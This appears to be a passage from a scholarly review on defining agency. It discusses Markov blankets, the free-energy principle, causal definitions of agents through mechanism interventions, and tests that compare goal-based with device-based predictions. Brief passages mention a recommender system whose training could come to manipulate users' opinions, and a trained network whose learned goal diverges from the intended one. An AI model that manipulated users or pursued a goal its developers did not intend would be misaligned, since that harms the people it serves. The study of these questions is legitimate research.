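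Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, draws a much stronger conclusion, citing a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket between two parts of a system approaches 1 as the system grows. These are "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. The blanket index, which measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, tends to zero as the system grows. If the result applies as widely as Ramstead says, to "essentially all systems", then counterexamples from small systems are a poor guide to anything as large as a cell, and having a blanket does not distinguish a cell from other large systems.

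Pearson tested the condition directly in a simulation. In the Gray–Scott model, two chemicals react and diffuse across a surface, and one of them forms spots that grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die. Among simple things, these spots seem good candidates for having Markov blankets. Pearson recorded the average concentration in each spot's core and in a ring around it, for about 96,000 snapshots of spots, and measured how strongly the two averages depend on each other once some feature of the boundary is fixed. A perfect blanket would reduce this dependence to zero.

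| What is fixed | Remaining dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of both chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Fixing the flow increases the dependence between the two sides. The flow depends on the difference between their concentrations, and anyone who knows that difference can work out one concentration from the other. Fixing the concentrations at the boundary removes only about a fifth of the dependence.

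A thicker boundary does screen the spot from its surroundings. When Pearson also fixed averages over a band of the surrounding field 24 pixels wide, about the radius of a spot, the dependence between the spot and everything just beyond the band fell from 0.173 to zero, within the error of the estimate. A band of 16 pixels was enough to screen disks of the same size drawn in the gaps between spots, so a patch of surface with no spot in it also has a blanket, and a thinner one.

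The simulation is a limited test. It uses averages, which may hide a better boundary variable. It considers single instants rather than the whole paths favoured in the later theory, and its chemistry is deterministic, although Friston's derivation assumes noise. None of these limits supports the claim that Markov blankets pick out the spots.

Pearson also constructed a variational free energy for the spots. It rises before a spot divides and falls afterwards, as supporters of the free-energy criterion would hope. But a simple measure of how far a spot's concentration profile departs from the average profile follows nearly the same curve (correlation 0.93). The model's two equations also contain nothing that computes a belief.

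### Whether the boundary belongs to the model or the world

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as an aid to calculation. In a causal graph, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Anyone who knows their values can ignore the rest of the graph when predicting the variable. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg and colleagues, 2022) calls a blanket used this way a Pearl blanket and contrasts it with a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a real boundary, such as a cell membrane, or at least a good approximation to one.

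A Pearl blanket can be very different from a Friston blanket, as the example of the mouse and its cheese shows. Suppose we add to the graph a person who decides where to put the cheese. The Pearl blanket of the mouse's movement then consists of the cheese's position and whether the mouse eats. Given those, the person's decision doesn't help predict the movement, but nobody would call the cheese part of the mouse's surface. Bruineberg and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about a Friston blanket in the world from a Pearl blanket found in a model.

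Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the warning but think it separates blankets as modelling tools from blankets as physical boundaries too sharply. A researcher can start with a blanket as a tool and gradually add what makes a boundary physical, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane, until the model makes specific claims about mechanisms. In their view the blanket is still useful because it specifies which parts of the model concern the boundary. That seems a fair account of how models improve, but it means that the added mechanisms, rather than the blanket, distinguish a cell from a patch of chemical field.

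Raja and colleagues make both objections in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). The trick is to impose a boundary on a system after the fact and then redescribe its behaviour as inference. They argue that this works for any dynamics, so it is hard to see what could count against the free-energy principle. They also argue that some interesting systems have no blanket, so the principle does not apply to them. A candle flame may be one such system, because its boundary shifts and its matter keeps changing.

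Ramstead agrees that the principle is at its core a modelling method and that the argument about missing blankets is valid, but denies the argument's premise. If nearly all large systems have soft blankets, perhaps flames do too. Ramstead also suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked", since a brain can track states of its own body. This rebuts the charge that the principle is false by largely conceding the charge that it excludes nothing.

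The two halves of Raja and colleagues' case are compatible because they concern different standards of independence. Exact independence at a thin boundary is a demanding standard, which Pearson's spots don't meet. Short-range interactions, however, almost guarantee approximate independence across a thick enough boundary.

### The steam governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous as an example of skilful regulation without computation.

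Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg have nevertheless given an active-inference account of it, and a simplified version shows how little such an account needs. Let $v$ be the engine's speed, and let $\mu$ be the speed at which the arms would rest at their present height. If friction keeps the arms from swinging back and forth, they settle towards the height that matches the current speed:

$$\dot{\mu} = k(v - \mu).$$

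The right-hand side is $-k$ times the slope of $\tfrac12 (v-\mu)^2$ with respect to $\mu$. This squared term is, up to a constant, the surprisal of a reading $v$ for someone who believes the speed is $\mu$ and expects measurement errors with a variance of 1. Suppose the engine jumps to 110 revolutions a minute while the arms are still at the height for 100. The "prediction error" is 10, and the arms rise, which reduces it. We can call this perception. As the arms rise, they also close the valve and bring the speed back down, which we can call action.

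The perceptual part of the free-energy account fits a thermometer equally well, since its mercury also settles towards a level that matches its surroundings. The active part excludes the thermometer, which regulates nothing, but includes every device with a working feedback loop. A defender can accept this, as Friston's group does for the thermostat, but then meeting the criterion means little. An engineer sets a governor's target speed through the linkage, and the equations are the same whether or not anything in the governor represents that speed.

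Seth and colleagues try to recover the distinction by separating *being* a model from *having* one. To an observer, the governor is a model of its environment because its arms mirror the engine's speed. A brain that generates predictions and corrects them has a model. They suggest that we have reason to say a system has a model if doing so leads to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made. The governor fails this test, as Dennett's lectern did, because we can predict its behaviour from its mechanics without attributing beliefs to it. But the test is not part of the free-energy equations, which hold whether a system has a model or only is one.

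Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, likewise points out that the equality of free energy and surprisal under an exact belief is no evidence that a system has a model or updates beliefs. Tanabe also shows that systems with different causal connections can have the same expected free energy. For example, three on-off units, each copying one unit with 75% reliability, can be connected in two ways. In one network, they copy each other in a ring. In the other, two copy each other and the third copies itself. If all three units are on, both networks give the same probabilities for every next state, so their expected free energy is the same (0.57 bits if no state is preferred). The result covers a single step from a single state and involves no choice of action. The networks' predictions would differ from other starting states.

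### Looking for blankets in data

So far, someone has always had to specify the boundary. This is harder for things that move, because a definition that picks out a boundary at each moment does not determine which boundary at the next moment belongs to the same thing. Biehl (2018) notes in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that this becomes a real problem when similar structures collide.

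*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds boundaries and follows them as they move. It fits a three-part model to measurements of many small elements over time.

- **Latent states.** A few unobserved variables summarise the environment ($s$), the boundary ($b$) and the object ($z$).
- **Labels.** At each moment every element has a label, "environment", "boundary" or "object", and its measurements depend only on the latent state with that label. Labels can change, so an object can move through a medium or exchange matter with its surroundings.
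- **Forbidden couplings.** The environment and the object may influence each other only through the boundary. In the matrix that carries the latent states forward one step, the corresponding blocks are zero:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0\\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz}\\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz}\end{bmatrix}.$$

An element's label also cannot change directly from "environment" to "object". The algorithm estimates the labels given the latent states, then the latent states given the labels, then the couplings, and repeats. It favours the simplest descriptions of the whole system.

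Beck and Ramstead tried the free-energy criterion on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along when they collide. In the most common solution, the swinging balls are the object, the resting balls are the environment, and balls briefly join the boundary at each impact. In the next most common, the resting balls are the boundary between a left-hand and a right-hand ball. Both solutions match ways people see the toy, but the object is different in each.

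On a burning fuse, the algorithm labels the flame as the object and the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary. The object travels along the fuse and disappears when the flame goes out. This is a good answer to the objection that flames cannot have blankets. Some runs label the burned section as the object instead, but those solutions score worse.

The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system in which a single point circles one of two regions and switches between them unpredictably. The algorithm labels the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between, so the "object" is a phase of the motion. In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, and early and late forms of both the membrane and the nucleus.

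Neither a flame nor half of a chaotic orbit is an agent, and Beck and Ramstead do not claim that either is. They write that a blanket indicates "a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems—and nothing else". They also note that every microscopic element has a blanket at every instant, so they need simplicity as an extra principle for choosing among blankets. Because the algorithm assumes that object and environment are not directly coupled, it can find a better or worse partition but never a direct link between the two.

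*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati 2026) extends the algorithm to product design, using the example of a cup, whose blanket should be its surface, including the wall, rim and handle. Possati simulated cups as 30 points along a vertical axis and added functional requirements, such as a target temperature for the outer wall. The algorithm balances fitting the data against meeting these requirements. For the same double-walled cup, the requirements for an espresso cup gave a blanket of 3 points and those for a travel mug gave 21. When the data contained almost no spatial information, the espresso requirements gave 6 points and the travel-mug requirements gave 3 in every run. Possati regards this dependence on requirements as a discovery about design, but it also makes it harder to hold that an object has a blanket independently of such requirements.

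Possati says the cup is not an agent. It has a blanket but "no active states", and the models that describe it belong to the designer. The free-energy framework therefore excludes inert things, since they do not act. But the pattern of couplings may not be enough to show which things are inert. The simplest arrangement that Friston and colleagues describe, which they illustrate with a cell, is a chain of external, sensory, active and internal states. The hand, the outer layer of the cup's wall, the inner layer and the tea form the same kind of chain, so going by the couplings alone, we could call the inner layer "active". Biehl and colleagues had already questioned whether "sensory" and "active" are suitable names for the links in such a chain.

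### What an agent needs besides a boundary

Biehl asks separately what makes something a distinct thing and what makes it an agent. Researchers often define agents as things that act, perceive and pursue goals. Biehl proposes that a thing is a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable, and notes that a soap bubble meets this condition without being an agent. The thesis then defines action and perception, but not the pursuit of goals.

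In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson keep Markov blankets only as modelling tools. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state, but argue that the standard of success comes from different places. A thermostat's standard is set by its user, while a cell's is its own continued existence, which depends on work the cell does. They distinguish autonomy, in which a system regenerates the structures that keep it going, from goal-directedness, in which its activity favours its survival. In their account, an agent must also change how it deals with its environment in anticipation of what may happen.

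The test of autonomy gives a clear reason to exclude the governor and the cup. It is less useful for a trained network, which does not regenerate its own hardware or parameters, and whose goal, if it has one, may be unrelated to its survival. A chess program, for example, could consistently pursue checkmate and still fail the test.

The blanket criterion has the opposite problem with networks. A frozen policy has a boundary by design, whatever it has learned, because the world affects it only through its inputs and it affects the world only through its outputs. Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary, regardless of what happens inside. A network that plans its way to a goal therefore counts as the same type of object as a lookup table that stores the network's response to every input, since their boundaries have the same statistics in the same environment.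 If a new environment did separate them, we could see the difference in their behavior without calculating a free energy.

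## The causal view that agents adapt when the effects of their actions change

Two systems that behave alike in one environment can behave differently when the environment changes. Kenton and colleagues use this fact to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

This view draws on Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's behaviour. A firm chooses a price because it expects that price to earn the most profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge something different. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water as well as a valve, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Both the price and the rock may be ideal for their present effects, but only the price was chosen for its effects.

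The firm can respond to the change only if it finds out about it, and the same is true of any system. This condition seems unproblematic for firms, but for trained networks the result of the test depends heavily on how the network is given information about the change.

### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

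A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. Either it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the best rule is to always choose right. The difference between the two choices' success probabilities is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so it is easy to work out what should happen when $p$ or $q$ changes.

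| $p$ (keeps its footing) | $q$ (cheese on the right) | Success if right | Success if left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

If the cheese moves to the left, or the ice starts to carry the mouse the wrong way, a mouse that knows this will switch to choosing left. If both happen, the two reversals cancel. In the last row, the cheese has become less reliable, but the mouse has no reason to react. An experimenter who sees no response to one change therefore hasn't shown that the mouse is indifferent to cheese.

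The mouse can learn $p$ and $q$ from experience. Kenton and colleagues imagine that it returns to the grid many times and bases its rule only on earlier trials.

### Turning mechanisms into variables

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has three variables: the choice $D$, the position $X$ and the utility $U$, with arrows $D \to X \to U$. It omits the slip probability and the cheese's usual location, because they describe how these variables depend on one another. A mechanised causal model adds variables for them. Each ordinary variable $V$, which Kenton and colleagues call "object-level", has exactly one mechanism variable $\tilde V$ that sets how $V$ depends on its object-level causes. Here $\tilde X$ is the slip probability, $\tilde U$ is the distribution of the cheese's location, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule.

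Arrows can also run between mechanisms. The mouse's graph contains $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ because the mouse's rule depends on the ice and the cheese. Unlike object-level arrows, arrows between mechanisms can form a loop, as when two competing firms each set their pricing rule based on the other's.

Causal models in machine learning usually assume that mechanisms don't depend on one another. For example, altitude affects temperature through the same physical law in every country, however high or low the country lies. A decision rule breaks this assumption because it depends on the mechanisms that determine the decision's effects.

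*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) showed that mechanism variables also let a model separate two kinds of intervention. An intervention on a mechanism, such as making the cheese more common on the left in every trial, comes before the agent has settled on a policy, so the agent can take it into account. An intervention on an object-level variable comes after the policy is settled, when it is too late to adapt. An example is moving the cheese in a single trial once the mouse has formed a habit.

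The definition of a goal needs one more tool, a way to cut a variable off from its causes that the mouse can learn about. A structural mechanism intervention on $V$ sets $\tilde V$ to a value $\tilde v$ at which $V$ ignores its object-level causes, $\mathrm{Pa}_V$:

$$\Pr\big(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}_V, \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v)\big) = \Pr\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v)\big).$$

For example, the experimenters could deliver cheese in 60% of trials wherever the mouse ends up.

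An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. $\tilde V$ can still respond to $\tilde W$ after structural interventions have cut $W$ off from everything it directly affects.
2. $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ once structural interventions have cut $V$ off from everything it directly affects.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. It meets the first because $U$ has no downstream effects to cut. It meets the second because, if the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved. The arrow from the ice to the rule fails the first condition because the slip probability stops mattering if the cheese arrives regardless of the mouse's position. The mouse therefore pursues cheese for its own sake and position only as a means.

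The second condition excludes mechanisms that merely change together. Suppose the cheese dispenser and the freezer share a switch, so that the ice gets slicker whenever cheese becomes more common. The ice would still change with the cheese even if the mouse's position didn't affect whether it ate. The arrow from the cheese to the ice is therefore not terminal, so the ice does not count as a decision.

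### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues find arrows using a method they call leave-one-out causal discovery. To learn whether $W$ directly affects $V$, they hold every other variable fixed by intervention, change $W$ alone, and see whether the distribution of $V$ changes. If it changes for at least one setting of the other variables, they draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$.

Algorithm 1 applies the method to every ordered pair of variables, both object-level and mechanism. The mouse's model has six variables, so it has thirty ordered pairs. The algorithm stops with an error if the result isn't a proper mechanised graph, for instance because a variable has two mechanisms. Otherwise it runs the extra experiments that the two conditions describe for each edge between mechanisms, and marks the terminal ones.

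Algorithm 2 identifies the agents. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge points to the variable's mechanism, a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism, and chance otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through others, belong to the same agent. For the mouse, this yields one decision ($D$), one utility ($U$) and one agent, although nobody specified in advance which variable was the choice or what the mouse wanted. A third algorithm converts the result back into a mechanised graph.

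Running the whole procedure would take a lot of computation. In an online discussion, Kenton estimated that the number of steps grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate counts the pairs of variables, but for each pair the procedure may have to try every combination of values of the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows much faster. Tom Everitt, a coauthor, replied that practical algorithms are almost beside the point because the work's main value is in clarifying concepts. Even if the experiment is impractical, being able to run it in principle gives a claim about agency a definite meaning.

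### What the correctness theorem assumes

The main theorem says that if a system really is a game between agents, and it satisfies five assumptions, the first two algorithms recover the game exactly. In plain words, the assumptions are these:

1. Different agents have separate concerns. If we link each decision to the utilities it affects (leaving out effects that run through another of the same agent's utilities), each connected group contains the decisions and utilities of one agent only.
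2. Agents respond optimally to every change in a mechanism, in every situation they could face.
3. When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the restrictive one and give two cases that violate it. In one, a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer, and both have the same utility. Algorithm 2 merges them into a single agent. In the other, an agent can affect its own utility only through the way a second agent reacts to its policy. The algorithm labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance, so it fails to identify that agent.

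The second assumption looks at least as demanding. It requires agents to play perfectly and learn of every change, which no animal or trained network does. A weaker guarantee holds without it. The algorithm will still find a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough to act on, and if the experimenters can change that thing's mechanism in a way that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. However, without the second assumption, the algorithm may also find decisions where there are none. The fifth assumption is realistic in a software simulation and in few other places.

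The fourth assumption takes for granted what a reader may most want to know, which is whether only agents' decisions adapt to their own downstream effects. If something else adapts in this way, the theorem no longer applies, but the algorithm still labels it a decision. The theorem therefore shows that the method can work out who wants what among ideal players, but not that whatever the method picks out is an agent.

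### Tiny decisions and lucky accidents

Kenton and colleagues present their definition as an improvement on the method of Orseau and colleagues, who compare descriptions of a system as an agent and as a device and favour the shorter one. Kenton and colleagues object that in very small problems there is nothing to compress, so "go right" describes the mouse on ice as briefly as any sentence about cheese. Changing $q$ to 0.1 distinguishes the two descriptions, because only the one about cheese predicts that the mouse will turn round.

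The other objection is that a compression test considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a lucky accident for an agent. The rock is a weak example because "it stays where it is" is shorter than any description of the rock as wanting to stop the water, so the test would probably classify it as a device. A stronger example would need complicated behaviour that happens to be just right for some outcome, and such accidents are rare.

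The two definitions disagree more seriously about systems whose skill comes from training. Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo's policy network as an agent. If the rules changed so that the lower score won, the frozen network would still play for the higher score, so it would not be an agent under the causal definition. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a graded measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, agrees with the compression definition here, because it can also attribute a goal to a fixed policy.

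### The policy or the process that made it

Kenton and colleagues address this consequence. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its design process therefore does adapt, and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is generally the agent and the frozen policy is not, since training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. They call this an insight, because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

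This insight has a practical use in assessing systems that recommend articles and earn their reward from the clicks that a model of the user predicts. An earlier analysis, which Everitt co-authored, had concluded that such a system has no incentive to shift its users' opinions, because its reward depends on the model and not on the users themselves. But developers commonly build these models from past users' clicks. If people's opinions had reacted differently to recommendations, those clicks would have been different, and so would the model and the policy that training produced from it. Only the mechanised graph contains this path from people's reactions to the policy. The path is a good reason to worry about the proposed design even though the finished policy is frozen, because the worry concerns the whole training arrangement.

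The result can also depend on how detailed the model is. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward of each action, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If the model includes both, the algorithms find two agents: the actor, which pursues a high prediction, and the critic, which pursues accuracy. Neither pursues the reward, although together they learn to get it. If the model leaves out the critic, the algorithms find a single agent that pursues the reward. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, proved that the simpler model is a legitimate summary of the detailed one, meaning that corresponding interventions on the two have the same results.

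Jørgensen and colleagues also measured group agency. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, whose voters set national pollution levels. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with one utility function. Compared with always predicting the original levels, this reduced the error by 95% under a voting scheme designed to elicit honest preferences and by 89% when the median vote won, but increased it by 9% when a random citizen dictated the outcome. Whether a country adapts as a single agent would can therefore depend on how its citizens' preferences are combined.

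How a network adapts during training may not show what the trained network pursues. Suppose engineers train a network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lies under a lamp. If they had hidden the cheese in dark corners instead, training would have produced a network that searched dark corners. The policy and its training together adapt to the cheese, so the algorithms identify cheese as the goal, although the network itself may have learned to go to lamps. Moving the cheese away from the lamp in one maze would reveal this, but that is an object-level intervention, and Algorithm 2 identifies goals only from arrows between mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing behaviour under interventions may distinguish true goals from ones that merely coincide with them in familiar conditions.

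Including the creation process also makes many more things count as agents. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. If the model contains a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the correctness of the reading, the test classifies the blueprint as a decision and the correctness of the reading as the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes a decision aimed at correct readings, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. They find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But the same reasoning applies to Dennett's lectern, which its carpenter would have made taller for taller speakers, and even to a rock, if a plumber picked it to fit the pipe. In each case the agency belongs to a person in the process, and we don't learn whether the product itself is an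 agent.

The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish frozen policies from the lectern. Both count as agents if the creation process is included, and neither does if it is left out.

### Reflexes, ants and proper agents

When Kenton and colleagues presented their paper on the AI Alignment Forum, Ryan Carey, a co-author of the work on causal games, raised a difficulty with applying their definition to living things. An action's consequences come after it, so they cannot shape the policy that produced it. Something earlier, such as a belief or a history of similar actions, has to stand in for them. Carey asked which earlier things qualify, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, whether an ant decides to fight because something in it represents a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's expectations about the battle must be. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively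 right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to identify them.

Everitt answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, it reflects a decision by evolution and inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. The same reasoning applies to the ant. This is consistent, but it extends the thermometer's problem to biology. Evolution has shaped nearly every part of an organism according to the effects it has, so a kidney would inherit agency just as a reflex does.

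Everitt then proposed a narrower category, "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than only through the evolution, design or training that made them. A human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without having to evolve again, but the ant probably would not. Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed, but this is the category that matters for a frozen network, because it tests what the finished system can do rather than what its makers would have done.

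*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Everitt, replaces the single line between inherited and proper agency with a scale. A species adapts to cold by growing thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The essay uses Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others, and puts language models in the last group, partly because a prompt can teach them things. Adaptation can then vary in speed, effectiveness and the range of changes it handles. One could measure its effectiveness by how much performance a system loses when the environment changes. Adapting well to a broad range of changes also seems to require an internal model of causes and effects, a claim that theorems now support.

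On this scale, a thermostat alone doesn't adapt at all, but a thermostat together with its designers adapts over years. A network with frozen weights may fall anywhere on the scale, depending on what it can do between one input and the next.

### Who decides what counts as a mechanism

The definition relies on a division between object-level variables and mechanisms but does not say how to draw it. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw, even though MacDermott and Everitt also worked on the paper that proposed the definition. They point out that the mouse that sees its cheese has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, except that in the first case no variables are labelled as mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent there only if we add the labels, although the causal model is essentially the same either way. Intuitively, the cheese's location can be either an input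 that the mouse responds to or a circumstance that its policy adapts to. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure avoids the problem by using ordinary causal models.

A related worry is that if an experimenter can neither set a mechanism nor observe it separately from the variable it governs, the mechanism may only be a way of describing that variable's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues partly accept this, since they advise modellers to use only variables, including mechanisms, that they know how to measure and change.

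Everitt's reply to Carey was that repetition supplies the division. The paper's example is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. Write $X_1$ and $U_1$ for the choice and reward in round one, and $X_2$ and $U_2$ for those in round two. The mechanism that generates rewards affects the first reward, and the learner uses that reward to update its policy:

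$$\tilde U_1 \to U_1 \to \tilde X_2.$$

If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, the path through $U_1$ becomes a direct arrow, $\tilde U_1 \to \tilde X_2$. Since the same mechanism generates rewards in both rounds, we can merge $\tilde U_1$ with $\tilde U_2$, and likewise merge the two policies. The result is $\tilde U \to \tilde X$, a terminal edge. This edge summarises ordinary learning over time, although it seems to run backwards, from a consequence to the policy behind it.

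*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a thesis that Everitt helped supervise, develops this derivation into a general method. The method starts with a model of the whole learning process, in which parameters update from one round to the next, and derives from it a second model of the system after learning has settled. Under certain conditions, the second model describes goal-directed behaviour. The arrows between mechanisms then follow from how the system learns, so the modeller doesn't have to assume them.

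The reply answers much of the objection. In a repeated game, a mechanism is whatever governs each round, so the modeller can measure it by watching many rounds and change it by changing all of them. The modeller can't create an agent by relabelling a variable. But the modeller still has to decide what counts as a round, which is easy for a slot machine and hard for a conversation or a career. The derivation also assumes that policies stay fixed within a round, whereas a person can abandon a policy after one bad experience.

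### Frozen networks that adapt within an episode

In the simplest case, a network has no memory. If its inputs don't reveal that its actions have new effects, it keeps acting as before, like a driver who doesn't know that someone has reversed the steering. The causal test then gives the same result whether training has produced a planner or a table of stored responses.

A frozen network with a memory can do more. Suppose one plays the ice game many times in a single episode and remembers only the previous trial. It chooses at random first, then repeats its last choice if that earned cheese and switches if it didn't. With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left fails 70% of the time. Whatever the network did last, it therefore goes right next with probability 0.7. If the cheese moves, so that $q = 0.1$, this probability falls to 0.3, even though the network's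 parameters haven't changed.

Treat each trial as a round, and let the decision rule be how often the network chooses right. The rule responds to the distribution of the cheese. If we cut the network's choice off from its position, it chooses right half the time wherever the cheese is, so the arrow from the cheese to the rule is terminal. If we make the cheese independent of position, the ice stops mattering, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal. This is the same graph as the mouse's, and Algorithm 2 finds an agent that pursues cheese. (The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because an optimal player would learn to choose right every time.)

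If we count the remembered trial as part of the network's input, the network's rule never changes. It always takes the last choice and its outcome and returns the next choice, so the algorithm finds no agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any policy counts as adaptive or fixed depending on which changes in behaviour one has agreed to treat as adaptation.

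A proposition by Jørgensen and colleagues shows exactly where the two descriptions part. Since a constant utility function makes every variable an agent, they reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for variables whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They then prove that parts with unchanging mechanisms cannot add up to a non-trivial agent in a higher-level description, provided that the description keeps apart all the inputs that the parts can tell apart. Describing the network trial by trial breaks this proviso, because it lumps together trials with different histories. (Their term does less than it may seem to, since a constant utility function still fits any mechanism that varies. The freezer that shares a switch with the cheese dispenser would be a non-trivial agent, which is why the second condition on terminal edges is worth keeping.)

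The trial-by-trial description seems better for most purposes. It predicts what the network will do when the consequences of its actions change, and it identifies cheese, rather than the right-hand square, as the network's goal. It does this without relying on the training process, so the network meets Everitt's standard for a proper agent, at least within this small game. Anyone who finds it absurd to call a one-sentence rule an agent has a reason to prefer a measure of how broadly and how well a system adapts over a yes-or-no test.

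Whether a language model counts as adapting can depend on how it learns of the change. If an experimenter swaps the effects of two commands and says so in the prompt, a model with frozen weights may swap the commands it issues. This is adaptation to a change in what its actions do if the message counts as part of the intervention. But if the message is treated as an input and held fixed while only the effects change, the model may not respond until it sees some results. The model would also have swapped the commands if the message had been false, but that doesn't show that it has no goal, since a firm seeking profit would also change its price if it believed a false report about its customers.

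## Goals as predictors of behaviour

The causal test requires someone to change what a system's actions do and see whether the system responds. Another kind of test measures how well a goal predicts what the system already does, without changing its surroundings. This is a quantitative version of Dennett's criterion. It can be applied to a frozen policy, since we can try to predict a fixed rule as easily as a changing one. The standard of comparison matters. Orseau and colleagues compare a goal's predictions with those of a rule that involves no goal, while MacDermott and colleagues compare them with chance.

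### A contest between agents and devices

In the method of Orseau and colleagues, a system receives a sequence of inputs $x$ and returns a sequence of outputs $y$. A device is any function from the history so far to probabilities for the next output. An agent is a utility function $u$ together with a policy $\pi_u$ that pursues it with occasional mistakes. The observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, and so averages over all the candidates of each kind, with a prior weight $w$ for each:

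$$M_{\text{dev}}(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_{\text{agt}}(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_{\text{agt}}(y \mid x)}{M_{\text{agt}}(y \mid x) + M_{\text{dev}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the method works out the best moves from every square, and the agent makes one of them with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. Because the observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$, the method averages over its possible values. The devices react only to what is in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons) and to its last move.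 That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are more than $10^{14}$ deterministic devices.

The table gives each description's negative log likelihood for some of the tested paths, which is $-\ln$ of the probability that the description assigned to the whole sequence of moves. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
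| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then going to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

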